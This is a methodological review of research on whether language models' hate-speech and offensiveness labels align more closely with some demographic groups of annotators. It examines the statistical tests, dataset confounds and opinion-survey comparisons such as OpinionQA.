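"Attitudes" is a larger set of posts from the study by Sap and colleagues. Annotators for MHS and NLPositionality judged whether a post is hate speech, while annotators for the other three datasets judged how offensive it is or whether it could offend anyone. MHS and SBIC together supply 91% of the labels, so a pooled analysis would mostly reflect those two datasets.

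These are GPT-4o mini's correlations with each group's average labels:

| Group | Attitudes | MHS | NLPositionality | POPQUORN | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Women | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Asian | – | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Black | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Hispanic | – | 0.43 | 0.59 | – | 0.61 |
| White | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

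The choice of dataset affects the correlation more than the choice of group does. GPT-4o mini's lowest correlation in Attitudes, 0.72 with Black annotators, is higher than its correlation with any group in the other four datasets.

### What the permutation test shuffled

All of GPT-4o mini's and Gemini's correlations pass the permutation test. The meaning of this result depends on what the researchers shuffled, which their paper describes in two ways. The main text says they shuffled "demographic information", which would be a membership shuffle. The captions in the appendix and in the earlier preprint refer to "random label permutations", which could mean either the posts' labels or the annotators' demographic labels.

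The results suggest that the test shuffled labels rather than group membership. The correlation with all annotators together is also higher than its shuffled values. Reassigning demographic profiles can't change the average over all annotators, so a membership shuffle would have left this correlation unchanged.

In POPQUORN, GPT-4o mini's correlation with Black annotators was higher than in the membership shuffles. This is unexpected because the correlation is 0.42, while group size alone predicts about 0.5, so it should rank low among the shuffles.

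The few exceptions also fit this reading. In NLPositionality, Solar's correlations with Asian, Black and Hispanic annotators were so low that some label shuffles exceeded them. Its correlation with Black annotators was 0.13, with a confidence interval that implies a sample of about 200 posts. With that many posts, roughly 3% of shuffles would reach 0.13.

The permutation test therefore supports only the weakest alignment claim, that the models' labels are related to each group's. Alipour and colleagues recognise this and test the gaps between groups separately.

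### Steiger's Z

Their main test for a gap is *Steiger's Z*, which compares two correlations that share a variable, here the model's labels. The test accounts for the two correlations moving together. If a sample happens to contain many posts that the model labels poorly, the model's correlations with both groups will fall, so the gap between them varies less than it would with two separate samples.

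It first converts each correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

because z varies from sample to sample by about the same amount whether the correlation is high or low. For n posts, the test statistic is

Z = (z for A − z for B) × √((n − 3)/(2 − 2s)),

where s measures how closely the two z values rise and fall together across samples. If c is the correlation between the two groups' own scores and m is the average of the model's two correlations,

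s = [c(1 − 2m²) − ½m²(1 − 2m² − c²)]/(1 − m²)².

Suppose a model correlates at 0.66 with group A and 0.59 with group B on the same 300 posts. If the groups' scores correlate with each other at 0.8, s is 0.69, Z is 2.5 and the p-value is 0.01. If they correlate at 0.5, s is 0.31, Z is 1.7 and the p-value is 0.09. Whether the same gap is significant therefore depends on how similarly the two groups judge the posts.

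Steiger's Z treats the posts as a random sample but the group scores as fixed. It therefore can't distinguish a real gap from one that comes only from noise in a small group's scores, and with enough posts, a gap of that kind will be significant.

Alipour and colleagues then apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction. They report 27 gaps per model, for a total of 81 in the final paper and 54 in the preprint, which covered only GPT-4o mini and Gemini. GPT-4o mini's correlations are the same in both versions, but four of its gaps had corrected p-values below 0.05 in the preprint and above 0.05 in the final paper, probably because adding Solar increased the number of comparisons and made the correction stricter. Some results near the threshold therefore depend on which other models the researchers chose to test.

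### Which gaps recur

The researchers also bootstrapped each gap. They resampled the labels 1,000 times and recomputed the difference between the two correlations. These are the 95% intervals for GPT-4o mini, where a positive number means that the first group named has the higher correlation:

| Gap | Attitudes | MHS | NLPositionality | POPQUORN | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women − men | −0.02 to 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 | −0.01 to 0.07 | −0.03 to −0.02 |
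| White − Hispanic | – | 0.01 to 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.15 | – | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| White − Asian | – | 0.05 to 0.11 | −0.06 to 0.10 | 0.14 to 0.27 | 0.05 to 0.07 |
| White − Black | 0.05 to 0.12 | 0.04 to 0.09 | 0.09 to 0.34 | 0.19 to 0.29 | 0.09 to 0.13 |

All three models correlated more closely with women's labels than with men's in four datasets, and more closely with men's in SBIC. For GPT-4o mini and Gemini, the gender gap is significant only in MHS and SBIC, so a researcher who had only one of those datasets could have reported that models align with women (MHS) or with men (SBIC). Both gaps are 0.03 or less, and they are significant largely because those datasets have so many posts. In further tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on Attitudes and POPQUORN, women had the higher correlation in only three of the six comparisons.

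The gap between White and Hispanic annotators also reverses between datasets. GPT-4o mini and Gemini correlate slightly more closely with Hispanic annotators in SBIC, but more closely with White annotators in MHS and NLPositionality.

The results for Asian annotators are more consistent than the paper's summary suggests. In all four datasets that include Asian annotators, all three models correlated less with their labels than with White annotators' labels. The gap in NLPositionality is not significant, but its interval is wide enough to include the gaps in MHS and SBIC.

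Only the gap between White and Black annotators has the same direction in all five datasets for all three models. After the Holm–Bonferroni correction, 14 of these 15 gaps are significant, all except Solar's in NLPositionality. However, White annotators are the larger group in every dataset, so group size pushes the gap in the same direction each time. In POPQUORN, group size alone could account for about 0.17 of GPT-4o mini's 0.25 gap.

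The category "Black annotators" also covers different people in different datasets. In POPQUORN, GPT-4o mini correlated at 0.48 with Black women and 0.28 with Black men, though each figure comes from a small part of a group of about 32 people. SBIC has almost no Black men, so its gap is essentially between Black women and White annotators.

Some of the published intervals don't contain the gap between the published correlations. In SBIC, GPT-4o mini's correlations with White and Asian annotators differ by 0.10, but the interval for that difference runs from 0.05 to 0.07. This is probably because the researchers computed each gap only on posts that both groups had labelled, as Steiger's Z requires.

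The intervals for Asian and Black annotators in MHS support this explanation. GPT-4o mini's separate correlations with these groups are accurate to within about 0.02, but the interval for the gap between them is 0.17 wide. If annotators were assigned to comments at random, only about 900 of the 39,263 comments would have labels from both groups, and an interval based on 900 comments would be about 0.15 wide. If the explanation is right, some of the difference between the correlations in SBIC arose because the groups judged different posts.

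### Resampling labels instead of people

The bootstrap also resamples individual labels as if each came from a different person, so its intervals will usually be too narrow.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, examined the same problem in human labels. Every label comes from one person judging one post, and they note that most analyses don't account for both. When they gave each post and each annotator a separate baseline in POPQUORN and MHS, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect on its own in either dataset. Pei and Jurgens had found such effects in POPQUORN using a baseline for each comment but not for each annotator. Maurer and colleagues suggest that the annotator baseline may explain the difference. Their method also shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, so it could have missed modest ones.

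For the gaps between models and groups, the problem is probably worst in SBIC, where 280 people gave an average of 391 labels each. By the published percentages, only about 18 of them were Hispanic and about a dozen were Black. In DICES-350, individual annotators' correlations with GPT-4 had a standard deviation of about 0.1. If SBIC's annotators vary as much, chance differences in who took part give the gap between White and Hispanic annotators a standard error of roughly

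0.1 × √(1/231 + 1/18) = 0.024.

A 95% interval would then be about 0.10 wide, five times the published width, and would easily include zero. Hispanic annotators' slight lead in SBIC could therefore be due to which annotators happened to sign up. Men's lead over women would be borderline. The gap between White and Black annotators would remain, with an interval of about 0.05 to 0.17.

In MHS, thousands of people gave about 12 labels each, so resampling people would change the gender interval much less than in SBIC. An interval from SBIC may look as precise as one from MHS, but it is much weaker evidence about people outside the dataset.

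### Averages and majority votes

The results so far use each group's average label, rounded to the nearest whole number. When Alipour and colleagues repeated the analysis with the majority label, the gap between White and Black annotators was significant in 6 of 15 cases, down from 14.

In POPQUORN, using majority labels instead of averages roughly halved GPT-4o mini's gap, from 0.25 to 0.13. Its correlation with Black annotators barely changed, from 0.42 to 0.43, while its correlation with White annotators fell from 0.67 to 0.56. Group size can explain this difference. Comments with any Black annotators have only one or two, so the average and the majority are often the same. White annotators gave about six labels per comment, and a majority vote discards much of the extra information that an average uses. For example, if six people rate a comment 1, 1, 1, 3, 4 and 4, the majority label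 is 1, the same as if all six had chosen 1, while the rounded average is 2.

With majority votes, Gemini's interval for the gap between White and Black annotators in NLPositionality runs from −0.03 to 0.27, which includes zero. In Attitudes, Gemini's correlation with majority votes is slightly higher for Black annotators (0.85) than for White annotators (0.84), whereas with averages it was lower (0.76 and 0.82). Majority votes raised the correlations with both groups, so the explanation for POPQUORN doesn't apply to Attitudes. How ties are treated may matter, since two people who disagree have no majority.

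Both methods are valid, but they measure different things. The majority label may suit a platform that removes a post when most reviewers object, while the average may suit a researcher studying how strongly a group objects. A gap that is significant with only one method is weaker evidence that a model is closer to a group.

### Other models and other questions

The gap between a model's correlations with White and Black annotators also depends on the model and the question. In the original NLPositionality study, GPT-4's correlations were almost equal, at 0.38 with White annotators and 0.37 with Black annotators. In nearly the same data, Alipour and colleagues found correlations of 0.66 and 0.41 for GPT-4o mini.

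Part of the difference may come from the prompt. Brown and colleagues point out that the original study asked its annotators about hate speech but applied a broader standard to the models, one that included rude or unreasonable language. Alipour and colleagues asked the models and the annotators the same question. The two studies also used different models, so we can't tell from comparing them how much the wording mattered.

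Brown and colleagues also compared GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash with individual annotators in four sets of labels. Within each set, the models generally agreed more often with the same groups, but those groups changed from one set to another. Agreement was lower with White annotators and with men in NLPositionality, but here the models agreed more often with White annotators in both POPQUORN tasks and with men in a set of Wikipedia comments. The differences were small, with estimated probabilities of agreement between 0.46 and 0.55. The amount of disagreement among annotators about a post predicted a model's agreement far better than any demographic trait did.

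Their results don't directly contradict the recurring gap between White and Black annotators, because they combined all non-White annotators into one group. In NLPositionality, Asian annotators gave more than twice as many labels as Black annotators, so a lower rate of agreement with Black annotators could easily have little effect on the combined rate.

### Does a match carry over to another dataset?

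When two datasets disagree about a group, they usually also differ in their posts, their annotators and the question asked. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, tried to keep the annotators fixed. They used four small open models, two Llama and two Qwen, and four datasets about hate speech, violence, offensiveness and unacceptable comments.

For each human label, their measure compares the probability a model assigns to each possible label with an ideal value, which is 1 for the label the person chose and 0 for every other label. They square the differences and average them. A score of zero means that the model assigned a probability of 1 to the person's label.

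Lai and colleagues then summarise each annotator's scores by their quartiles, the three numbers that divide the scores into four equal parts. They make a similar summary for the model, which they call the "ghost annotator", using only posts where its label matches none of the human labels. They rank the human annotators by how similar their summaries are to the model's, and calculate what share of each demographic group falls in the most similar quarter. A group with no special relation to the model should have about 25% of its members there.

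All the human annotators in this comparison come from one dataset of offensiveness ratings, the only one of the four with a balanced mix of people. When the model's summary also came from that dataset, each model had a different closest group. For the larger Llama model it was women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania, and for the smaller one it was men in the same age range from the Indian cultural region. Of the young men from sub-Saharan Africa, 27% were in the quarter of annotators most similar to the larger Llama model, compared with 13% for the smaller one.

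With summaries from the other three datasets, the results were almost the same for every model. Young men from sub-Saharan Africa were always the least similar group, at about 21 to 22%, and women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania were always the most similar, at about 28 to 29%. Lai and colleagues conclude that the models share a bias, probably from their training text.

That conclusion is doubtful because the figures from the other datasets probably combine the four models. The reported share of 0.2145 for the 169 young men from sub-Saharan Africa corresponds to 36.25 people. The other shares in these results also correspond to multiples of a quarter of a person, whereas the shares from the annotators' own dataset correspond to whole people. The quarters would appear if each annotator were counted four times, once for each model. If so, the near-identical results are not separate evidence from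 four models.

The differences are also small. For a group of 169 people, chance typically shifts such a share by about 3 percentage points, or about half that if the four copies of each person vary independently. The lowest share is therefore only one or two standard errors below 25%, which is not unusual for the most extreme of ten groups. Lai and colleagues checked that the similarity scores as a whole differed from random ones, but that check doesn't test whether one group differs from another.

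Even without these problems, the study would not show whether a model's match with a group carries over to new members of that group. It changes the posts used to describe the model, but it always compares the model with people from the same dataset.

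## How the make-up of a dataset can create a group difference

Most of the group differences in the five datasets shrank, vanished or reversed from one dataset to another, even though the models stayed the same. Alipour and colleagues suggest that some of these differences come from who judged which posts, how strict those people were, and how much members of a group agreed. These features of a dataset can make a model look closer to one group even when both groups hold the same views. It is less clear how much of the observed gaps these features explain.

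### When groups judge different posts

Suppose a model's label matches the human label 90% of the time on clear posts and 60% of the time on hard ones, whoever the human is. If 80% of the posts that group A judges are clear, the model matches 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84% of A's labels. If only 40% of B's posts are clear, it matches 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 60% = 72%. The model appears to favour A by 12 percentage points, although nobody's group affects how they judge a post.

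This gap can be highly significant under an unrestricted membership shuffle, as with the easy and borderline batches earlier. Suppose each group has 50 people who judge 20 posts each, and 40 members of A and 20 members of B get only clear posts while the rest get only hard ones. If we shuffle the profiles among all 100 people, a gap of 12 points has a two-sided p-value of about 0.0005. If we shuffle only among people with the same kind of posts, most of the shuffled gaps fall between 9 and 15 points, so a gap of 12 is ordinary.

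Each person often judges a mixture of clear and hard posts, so there are no batches to shuffle within. The researcher can instead compare the groups separately on each kind of post, average the two gaps, and test that average. In the example, both gaps are zero. The strictest version compares only people who judged the same post, but it discards every post that only one group judged.

This works only if the researcher can tell which posts are hard. Suppose the researcher misclassifies a fifth of the clear posts as hard and a fifth of the hard posts as clear. The model then matches 88% of A's labels and 82% of B's on the posts marked clear, and 75% and 64% on those marked hard. More than half of the original gap remains after controlling for difficulty, so difficulty appears not to explain it.

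Correlations also depend on how much the posts' true scores vary. Suppose the model's errors have a variance of 0.5 for both groups. If the true scores of A's posts have a variance of 1, the model's correlation with them is √(1/1.5), or 0.82. If the true scores of B's posts have a variance of only 0.25, the correlation is √(0.25/0.75), or 0.58.

In real datasets, posts are distributed unevenly among annotators. Maurer and colleagues found that Hindu annotators in the Measuring Hate Speech data seemed to react differently to posts with many misspellings, slang words and non-Latin characters. When they inspected the data, they found that more Hindu annotators happened to have judged these posts and tended to rate them as not hateful. The researchers treat the effect as an artefact of sampling. They also point out that many posts in such datasets will be judged only by members of the majority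 groups.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, trained a model to predict how individuals would label the toxicity of comments. On a scale where 100 is perfect, it scored 68.0 for men and 62.2 for women. But people from different groups had mostly labelled different comments, so the researchers warn against comparing scores between groups. The gap of about six points may come from differences between the comments that men and women labelled.

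The content of the posts can also create a group difference. Maurer and colleagues found that hateful words affected older annotators' ratings in POPQUORN more than younger annotators' ratings. A dataset full of slurs could therefore show an age gap that a dataset of veiled insults would not. Each result would be real for its dataset but would not describe older people's judgments in general. Annotators noted language aimed at women in 20.6% of labels in MHS, compared with 7.6% in SBIC. This difference might help explain why the gender gap in the models' correlations reversed between those datasets, but Alipour and colleagues did not control for the target of a post.

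### When a few people stand in for a group

SBIC had about a dozen Black annotators, and its annotators gave 391 labels each on average. When a group has so few annotators, one of them can change its result. Suppose a model matches 70% of the labels from 11 members of a group and 50% of the labels from the twelfth. If the twelfth person gave 40% of the group's labels, the group's rate is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%, eight points lower than it would be without that person.

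People differ a great deal in how strict they are. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to each rate how offensive 40 online comments were. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, differences between countries for 2.9%, and differences between world regions for 0.7%.

Given these shares, individuals typically differ from their country's average by √0.395, or 0.63, standard deviations of the ratings, while countries differ from each other by √0.029, or 0.17. The average of 12 people will typically miss their country's average by 0.63/√12, or 0.18. Chance in who took part therefore shifts the average of a group this small about as much as countries typically differ.

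A model that readily calls posts offensive will match strict annotators more often than lenient ones. If a small group happens to include several strict people, the model will look closer to that group.

### When members of a group disagree

Disagreement within a group makes its average labels noisy, which lowers their correlation with a model's predictions, as in POPQUORN. It also lowers the share of individual labels that a model matches. Suppose the majority of group A and the majority of group B would choose the same label for every post, and a model always predicts that label. If on average 90% of A's members choose it but only 70% of B's do, the model matches 90% of A's labels and 70% of B's, even though it predicts both groups' majority label perfectly.

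Comparing people who judged the same posts doesn't remove this gap, because A's members agree with each other more than B's do. Whether the gap counts as misalignment depends on whether the model is supposed to match each group's majority or its individual members. The model matches B's majority label as often as A's, but a member of B is more likely than a member of A to disagree with its label.

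### When one name covers different people

Two datasets can use the same demographic category for quite different people. Attitudes, MHS and SBIC recruited annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. POPQUORN recruited its annotators through Prolific, and NLPositionality used volunteers. People from these sources may differ in age, politics or experience with annotation.

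The Chinese participants in the study by Davani and colleagues gave the lowest ratings of any country, averaging below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with more than 1.2 in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina. But two-thirds of them were aged 30 to 50, compared with at most half in any other country, and every participant had to report a high level of English. Davani and colleagues say the low ratings could reflect Chinese norms or something unusual about these particular participants.

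Leaving out that one pool also made another result significant. Davani and colleagues tested whether people in countries culturally closer to the United States find fewer comments offensive. With China included, ratings fell by 0.96 points for each point on an index of cultural similarity (p = 0.18). Without China, they fell by 1.54 points (p = 0.005).

### Testing difficulty, sensitivity and agreement

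Alipour and colleagues tried to measure these influences with a logistic regression on 219,359 labels from the five datasets. A logistic regression estimates how several factors change the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, in this case whether the model gave exactly the same label as a human annotator. The model did so about 60% of the time.

One version includes only the annotator's gender and ethnicity and the dataset. A second version adds:

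- *Difficulty*, which is higher the more evenly a post's labels spread across the scale. Formally, it is the negative Kullback–Leibler divergence between the labels and an even spread. On a three-point scale, it is −1.10 if everyone agrees and 0 if each label is equally common.
- *Sensitivity*, the annotator's rank among the people who judged the post, from least to most offended.
- *Agreement*, the distance between the annotator's label and the average label of their own group, with the sign reversed so that higher means closer. The regression includes one score for gender and one for ethnicity.
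- The offensiveness label, to allow for a model's general tendency to call posts offensive.

Alipour and colleagues drew on item response theory, which test designers use to separate a question's difficulty from the ability of the person answering it.

The results before and after adding these controls are below. Gender coefficients compare women with men, and ethnicity coefficients compare each group with White annotators. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

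| | GPT-4o mini, before | After | Gemini, before | After | Solar, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | −0.021* | −0.036* | −0.032* | −0.048* | 0.026* | −0.010 |
| Asian | −0.175* | −0.127* | −0.183* | −0.103* | −0.215* | −0.149* |
| Black | −0.071* | −0.118* | −0.035* | −0.025 | −0.073* | −0.177* |
| Hispanic | 0.049* | −0.045 | 0.031 | 0.002 | 0.102* | −0.006 |
| Difficulty | – | −1.747* | – | −1.692* | – | −0.999* |
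| Sensitivity | – | 0.499* | – | 0.513* | – | 0.448* |
| Agreement, ethnicity | – | 0.251* | – | 0.058* | – | 0.351* |
| Agreement, gender | – | 0.208* | – | 0.105* | – | 0.256* |
| Label | – | 1.788* | – | 1.390* | – | 2.848* |
| Pseudo-R² | 0.015 | 0.213 | 0.010 | 0.166 | 0.016 | 0.288 |

When the match rate is near 60%, a coefficient of −0.1 lowers it by about 2.4 percentage points. Before the controls were added, GPT-4o mini therefore matched Black annotators about 1.7 points less often than White annotators in the same dataset. The controls have much larger coefficients, each showing the effect of a change of two standard deviations. If other factors are average, GPT-4o mini's match rate falls from about 78% on a post one standard deviation easier than average to 39% on a post one standard deviation harder than average.

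*Pseudo-R²* is a rough equivalent, for yes-or-no outcomes, of the share of variation a regression explains. For GPT-4o mini, it rises from 0.015 to 0.213. Alipour and colleagues conclude that difficulty, sensitivity and agreement explain more of the variation than demographics do and help reconcile the conflicting results across datasets.

### Why the rise from 0.015 to 0.213 is hard to interpret

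Part of the rise comes from how the measures are defined, because the outcome and all the added controls depend on the annotator's label. When three people label a post, a model can match all three if they agree, but only one if they each give a different label. Brown and colleagues make the same point about their own measure of disagreement.

This can create an apparent effect of difficulty even when every post is equally hard. Suppose three people each give a post one of two labels, and each person independently has a 60% chance of matching the model. All three will match it on 21.6% of posts, and none will on 6.4%. These unanimous posts count as easy, and the model matches 0.216/(0.216 + 0.064), or 77%, of their labels. It matches 53% of the labels on the other posts. Comparing each person's label with the model's, but measuring difficulty from only the other two people's labels, would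 remove this effect. But posts in MHS and SBIC have only two or three labels on average, so the remaining labels would be a poor measure of how hard a post is.

The label control has a similar problem. The paper's text describes it as the post's label, but the notes to its results describe it as the annotator's own. If it is the annotator's own, it is one of the two labels compared in the regression's outcome. A model that calls most posts offensive will match most people who do the same. The pseudo-R² of 0.213 includes this control, so it doesn't show how much difficulty, sensitivity and agreement contribute.

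The starting value of 0.015 also includes differences between datasets. We can estimate from the published coefficients and the number of labels in each dataset that these differences account for about 0.014 of it, and gender and ethnicity for less than 0.001. Demographics therefore explain even less of the individual matches than the comparison suggests. But group averages can still differ consistently when demographics explain only a small share of the variation among individual labels.

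### Does difficulty explain the group gaps?

However strongly difficulty affects whether a model matches people, it can only create a gap between groups if some groups receive harder posts than others. The coefficient for difficulty doesn't show whether they did. Brown and colleagues tested the effect on group differences more directly by dropping annotator disagreement, their strongest predictor of a match, from their regression. The demographic results stayed largely the same, so although difficulty explained much of the agreement in their data, it explained little of the difference between groups.

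In the regression by Alipour and colleagues, adding the controls reduces GPT-4o mini's gap for Asian annotators by about a quarter and leaves no significant gap for Hispanic annotators. But the gap for women grows slightly, and the gap for Black annotators grows by two-thirds. Because the researchers added all the controls at once, we can't tell which controls caused each change.

The regression also can't show whether the controls explain why gaps differ between datasets, because it estimates one coefficient for women across all five. Testing that would require estimating a separate gender coefficient for each dataset, with and without the controls, to see whether the gender gaps in MHS and SBIC become more alike. MHS and SBIC supply about 91% of the labels, so the pooled coefficients mostly describe those two datasets.

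This may explain why GPT-4o mini's coefficient for women is negative, although its correlations were higher with women in four of the five datasets. SBIC, the exception, supplies half of the labels. The regression also uses a different outcome, exact match, which is affected by differences in level that a correlation ignores. The choice of outcome may affect the results for ethnicity too. In the correlations, the most consistent gap was between White and Black annotators, but in the regression without the controls, all three models have a larger gap for Asian than for Black annotators.

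The asterisks probably overstate the certainty of these results. The regression treats each label as separate evidence, although 280 people supplied half of them.

Group membership may shape annotators' sensitivity and agreement as well as their attitudes. Holding sensitivity and agreement constant would then remove some of the difference the researcher wanted to measure. The difficulty of assigned posts is a more plausible confounder, because an annotator's experience doesn't affect which posts they receive unless they choose their own tasks.

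### The gap that remains for Black annotators

The results with the controls are evidence that dataset make-up does not explain the whole group difference. GPT-4o mini and Solar still match Black annotators significantly less often than White ones, and both gaps are larger than without the controls. Alipour and colleagues acknowledge that their controls do not fully account for demographic gaps. For Gemini, however, the coefficient shrinks from −0.035 to −0.025 and is no longer significant.

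The growth in the other two models may come from how the regression measures agreement. When only one member of an ethnic group labels a post, the group's average is that person's own label, so their agreement score is perfect. SBIC has about 2.5 labels per post, so if Black annotators gave 4% of the labels, spread at random across posts, more than 90% of those labels would be the only one from a Black annotator on that post. The regression uses the same number of labels with and without the controls, so the researchers apparently kept these cases.

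Because higher agreement goes with more matches, the regression then predicts a higher match rate for Black annotators than it otherwise would, so the same observed rate falls further below the prediction. The three models fit this explanation, since the coefficient for ethnic agreement is largest for Solar, whose gap for Black annotators grows most, and smallest for Gemini, whose gap doesn't grow. But three models are too few to confirm it.

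Evidence from other methods suggests that some gap is real. When Occhipinti and colleagues removed the effect of group size, every instruction-tuned model still aligned more closely with White annotators. Their method compares groups on the same items, so differences in item difficulty can't explain that result, though the choice of annotators still could.

### From group averages to individuals

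Even from a real difference between group averages, we can infer little about any one member. Assuming otherwise is called the *ecological fallacy*. Suppose group A rates posts 0.3 points higher than group B on average, and members' typical ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8 within each group. A randomly chosen member of A will have a higher typical rating than a randomly chosen member of B only about 60% of the time.

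Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether group membership helps to predict individual labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people to build three versions of a model. The first learned from each person's other labels. The second also had a component for each demographic group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34. The third had the same components as the second, but the researchers shuffled people's group memberships.

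Real groups worked no better than shuffled ones. For women, the three versions scored 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4, and for men 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. The researchers found no significant difference between the versions for any group by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. However, every version was trained on each person's own labels. If women are stricter on average, a particular woman's labels may already reflect this, so adding her gender may not improve the model's predictions. Groups may therefore still judge differently, even though group membership added little to the information in individual labels. The researchers note that they did not test combinations of traits, and that groups might matter more on posts about those groups.

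Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) addressed some of these limits in a follow-up, *Beyond Demographics*. They trained Llama 3 8B on 147,297 labels from 2,614 people across five tasks, including POPQUORN's ratings and DICES-350. Some versions of the model received only the text. Others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both.

Demographics helped the model predict how annotators in its training data would label new texts, but each annotator's identification number helped much more. Adding demographics to the number brought no substantial gain. Demographics made almost no difference to predictions for annotators who were not in the training data.

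Among familiar annotators, the gains from demographic information were largest for people whose combination of traits nobody else in the test data shared. There was no consistent gain for people with common combinations. The model had apparently used rare profiles to identify individuals, without learning how people of that kind judge texts. Similarly, in a small group, a pattern that looks like the group's view may come from only one or two people.

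Demographics were more useful in other studies. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics predicted individual ratings better than identification numbers did. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports a strong relation between demographics and ratings, especially for age, in the toxicity dataset that the 2023 Orlikowski study had sampled, but only a weak relation in the DICES safety data. A relation with ratings is compatible with the earlier finding that real groups predicted no better than shuffled ones, because that experiment measured what demographics add once a model knows how a person labels other comments.

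### Values and demographics

People's values might be a better guide to their individual judgments than demographics are. Davani and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire with 36 statements about six moral values, each scored from 1 to 5. *Care*, for example, means avoiding physical or emotional harm to others. People who scored one point above their country's average on Care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For *Purity*, which concerns bodily and spiritual contamination, the difference was 0.05 points.

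A country's average Care score had no significant effect (p = 0.087), and the researchers conclude that individual values matter more than national ones. But the estimate for the national average, 0.27, was larger than the estimate for individual scores. It was also much less precise, because there were only 21 countries, so these results do not show that the two effects differ.

Davani and colleagues also write that moral values play a far more important role than geography. But the 39.5% of variation that lies between individuals reflects everything that makes people differ, not just their moral values. Two people whose Care scores differ by two points would be expected to differ by about 0.28 points in their ratings, which is less than the 0.39-point gap between the regions with the highest and lowest average ratings. Individual differences outweigh geography in these data, but Care explains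 only a small part of those differences.

When Maurer and colleagues randomly split the annotators of the same dataset into two halves, Care was the only annotator trait that had a clear effect on its own in both. That is some support for Care, but only about half of all the effects they found recurred, even though both halves judged the same comments and had similar demographics. In another dataset, opinions about each comment, such as whether a site should remove it, consistently predicted toxicity ratings. That is less informative, because asking whether a comment should be removed is close to asking how toxic it is.

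Political views can also matter. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) compared labels for social media posts about US elections. The strongest group difference it found was in how often people of different ideologies labelled posts as speculation. The association was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.06 for the label "conspiracy". The size of a group difference therefore depends on the question as well as the people.

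*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, likewise finds that demographics do not consistently explain differences on less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether words have similar meanings.

People's values can also affect which group a model appears to match. Davani and colleagues found that Perspective API's agreement with a person rose by 0.027 for each additional point that person scored on Care. If women recruited through one site have higher Care scores than women recruited through another, Perspective API may appear to match women better in the first site's data, even if men and women with the same values judge comments alike.

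## Opinion surveys: resembling a group without sharing its views

Researchers also compare models with groups on opinion polls, where people choose among fixed answers to questions about guns, religion or science. They again conclude that a model reflects the opinions of the groups its answers resemble most. Polls usually survey thousands of people, so most groups are much larger than in annotation studies. Even so, a model's answers can resemble a group's without depending on what its members think. For example, a model that spreads its answers evenly over the options will most resemble whichever group is most divided.

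### OpinionQA

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a dataset built from 15 American polls by the Pew Research Center. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions and the answers given by 60 demographic groups. One question asks whether people worry a lot, a little or not at all about being the victim of a mass shooting.

They put these questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the researchers labelled the answers A, B, C and so on, and recorded the probability of each letter. They treated these probabilities as the model's spread of opinion and compared them with the share of a group that chose each answer. To measure similarity, they divided the earth mover's distance between the two by its largest possible value and subtracted the result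 from 1. Occhipinti and colleagues later used the same measure on POPQUORN. A model's score for a group is its average similarity over all the questions, and 1 is a perfect match.

These are some of the scores for davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained further using people's feedback:

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
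| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.795 | 0.700 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.770 | 0.698 |

The base models were closest to people who were moderate, were Protestant or Catholic, and had low incomes. OpenAI's later models were closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people. All nine models had low scores for some groups, including widowed people and those aged 65 or over.

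Most of these gaps are only two or three hundredths, and group size may also affect the scores of the smallest groups, such as Orthodox Christians.

### The letter A

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) suspected that such scores reflect the groups more than the models. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. The questions cover facts about a person, such as their sex, whether they have health insurance and whether they gave birth in the past year.

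Some survey questions divide Americans much more evenly than others. Their answers split almost evenly on sex, but nearly everyone answers "no" to the question about giving birth. Each model, however, spread its answers about equally widely on every question, which suggested that it was responding to the layout more than the content.

To test this, the researchers put the answers in every order, or in a large sample of orders, and counted how often a model chose the one labelled A. With two answers, a model unaffected by the labels would choose A half the time. Every model was far from this baseline, and small models were furthest. GPT-2 could appear to represent a mostly male or a mostly female population, depending on which answer came first. When the researchers replaced the label B with I, small models then tended to choose I, perhaps because "I" often begins an English sentence.

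The researchers then averaged each model's answers over the different orders. The base models' averages were split almost perfectly evenly among the options on every question. Models with further training varied more, but their answers were still generally more even than Americans'. GPT-4 came closest to the census data, but on 19 of the 25 questions its answers were closer to an even split than to the census data.

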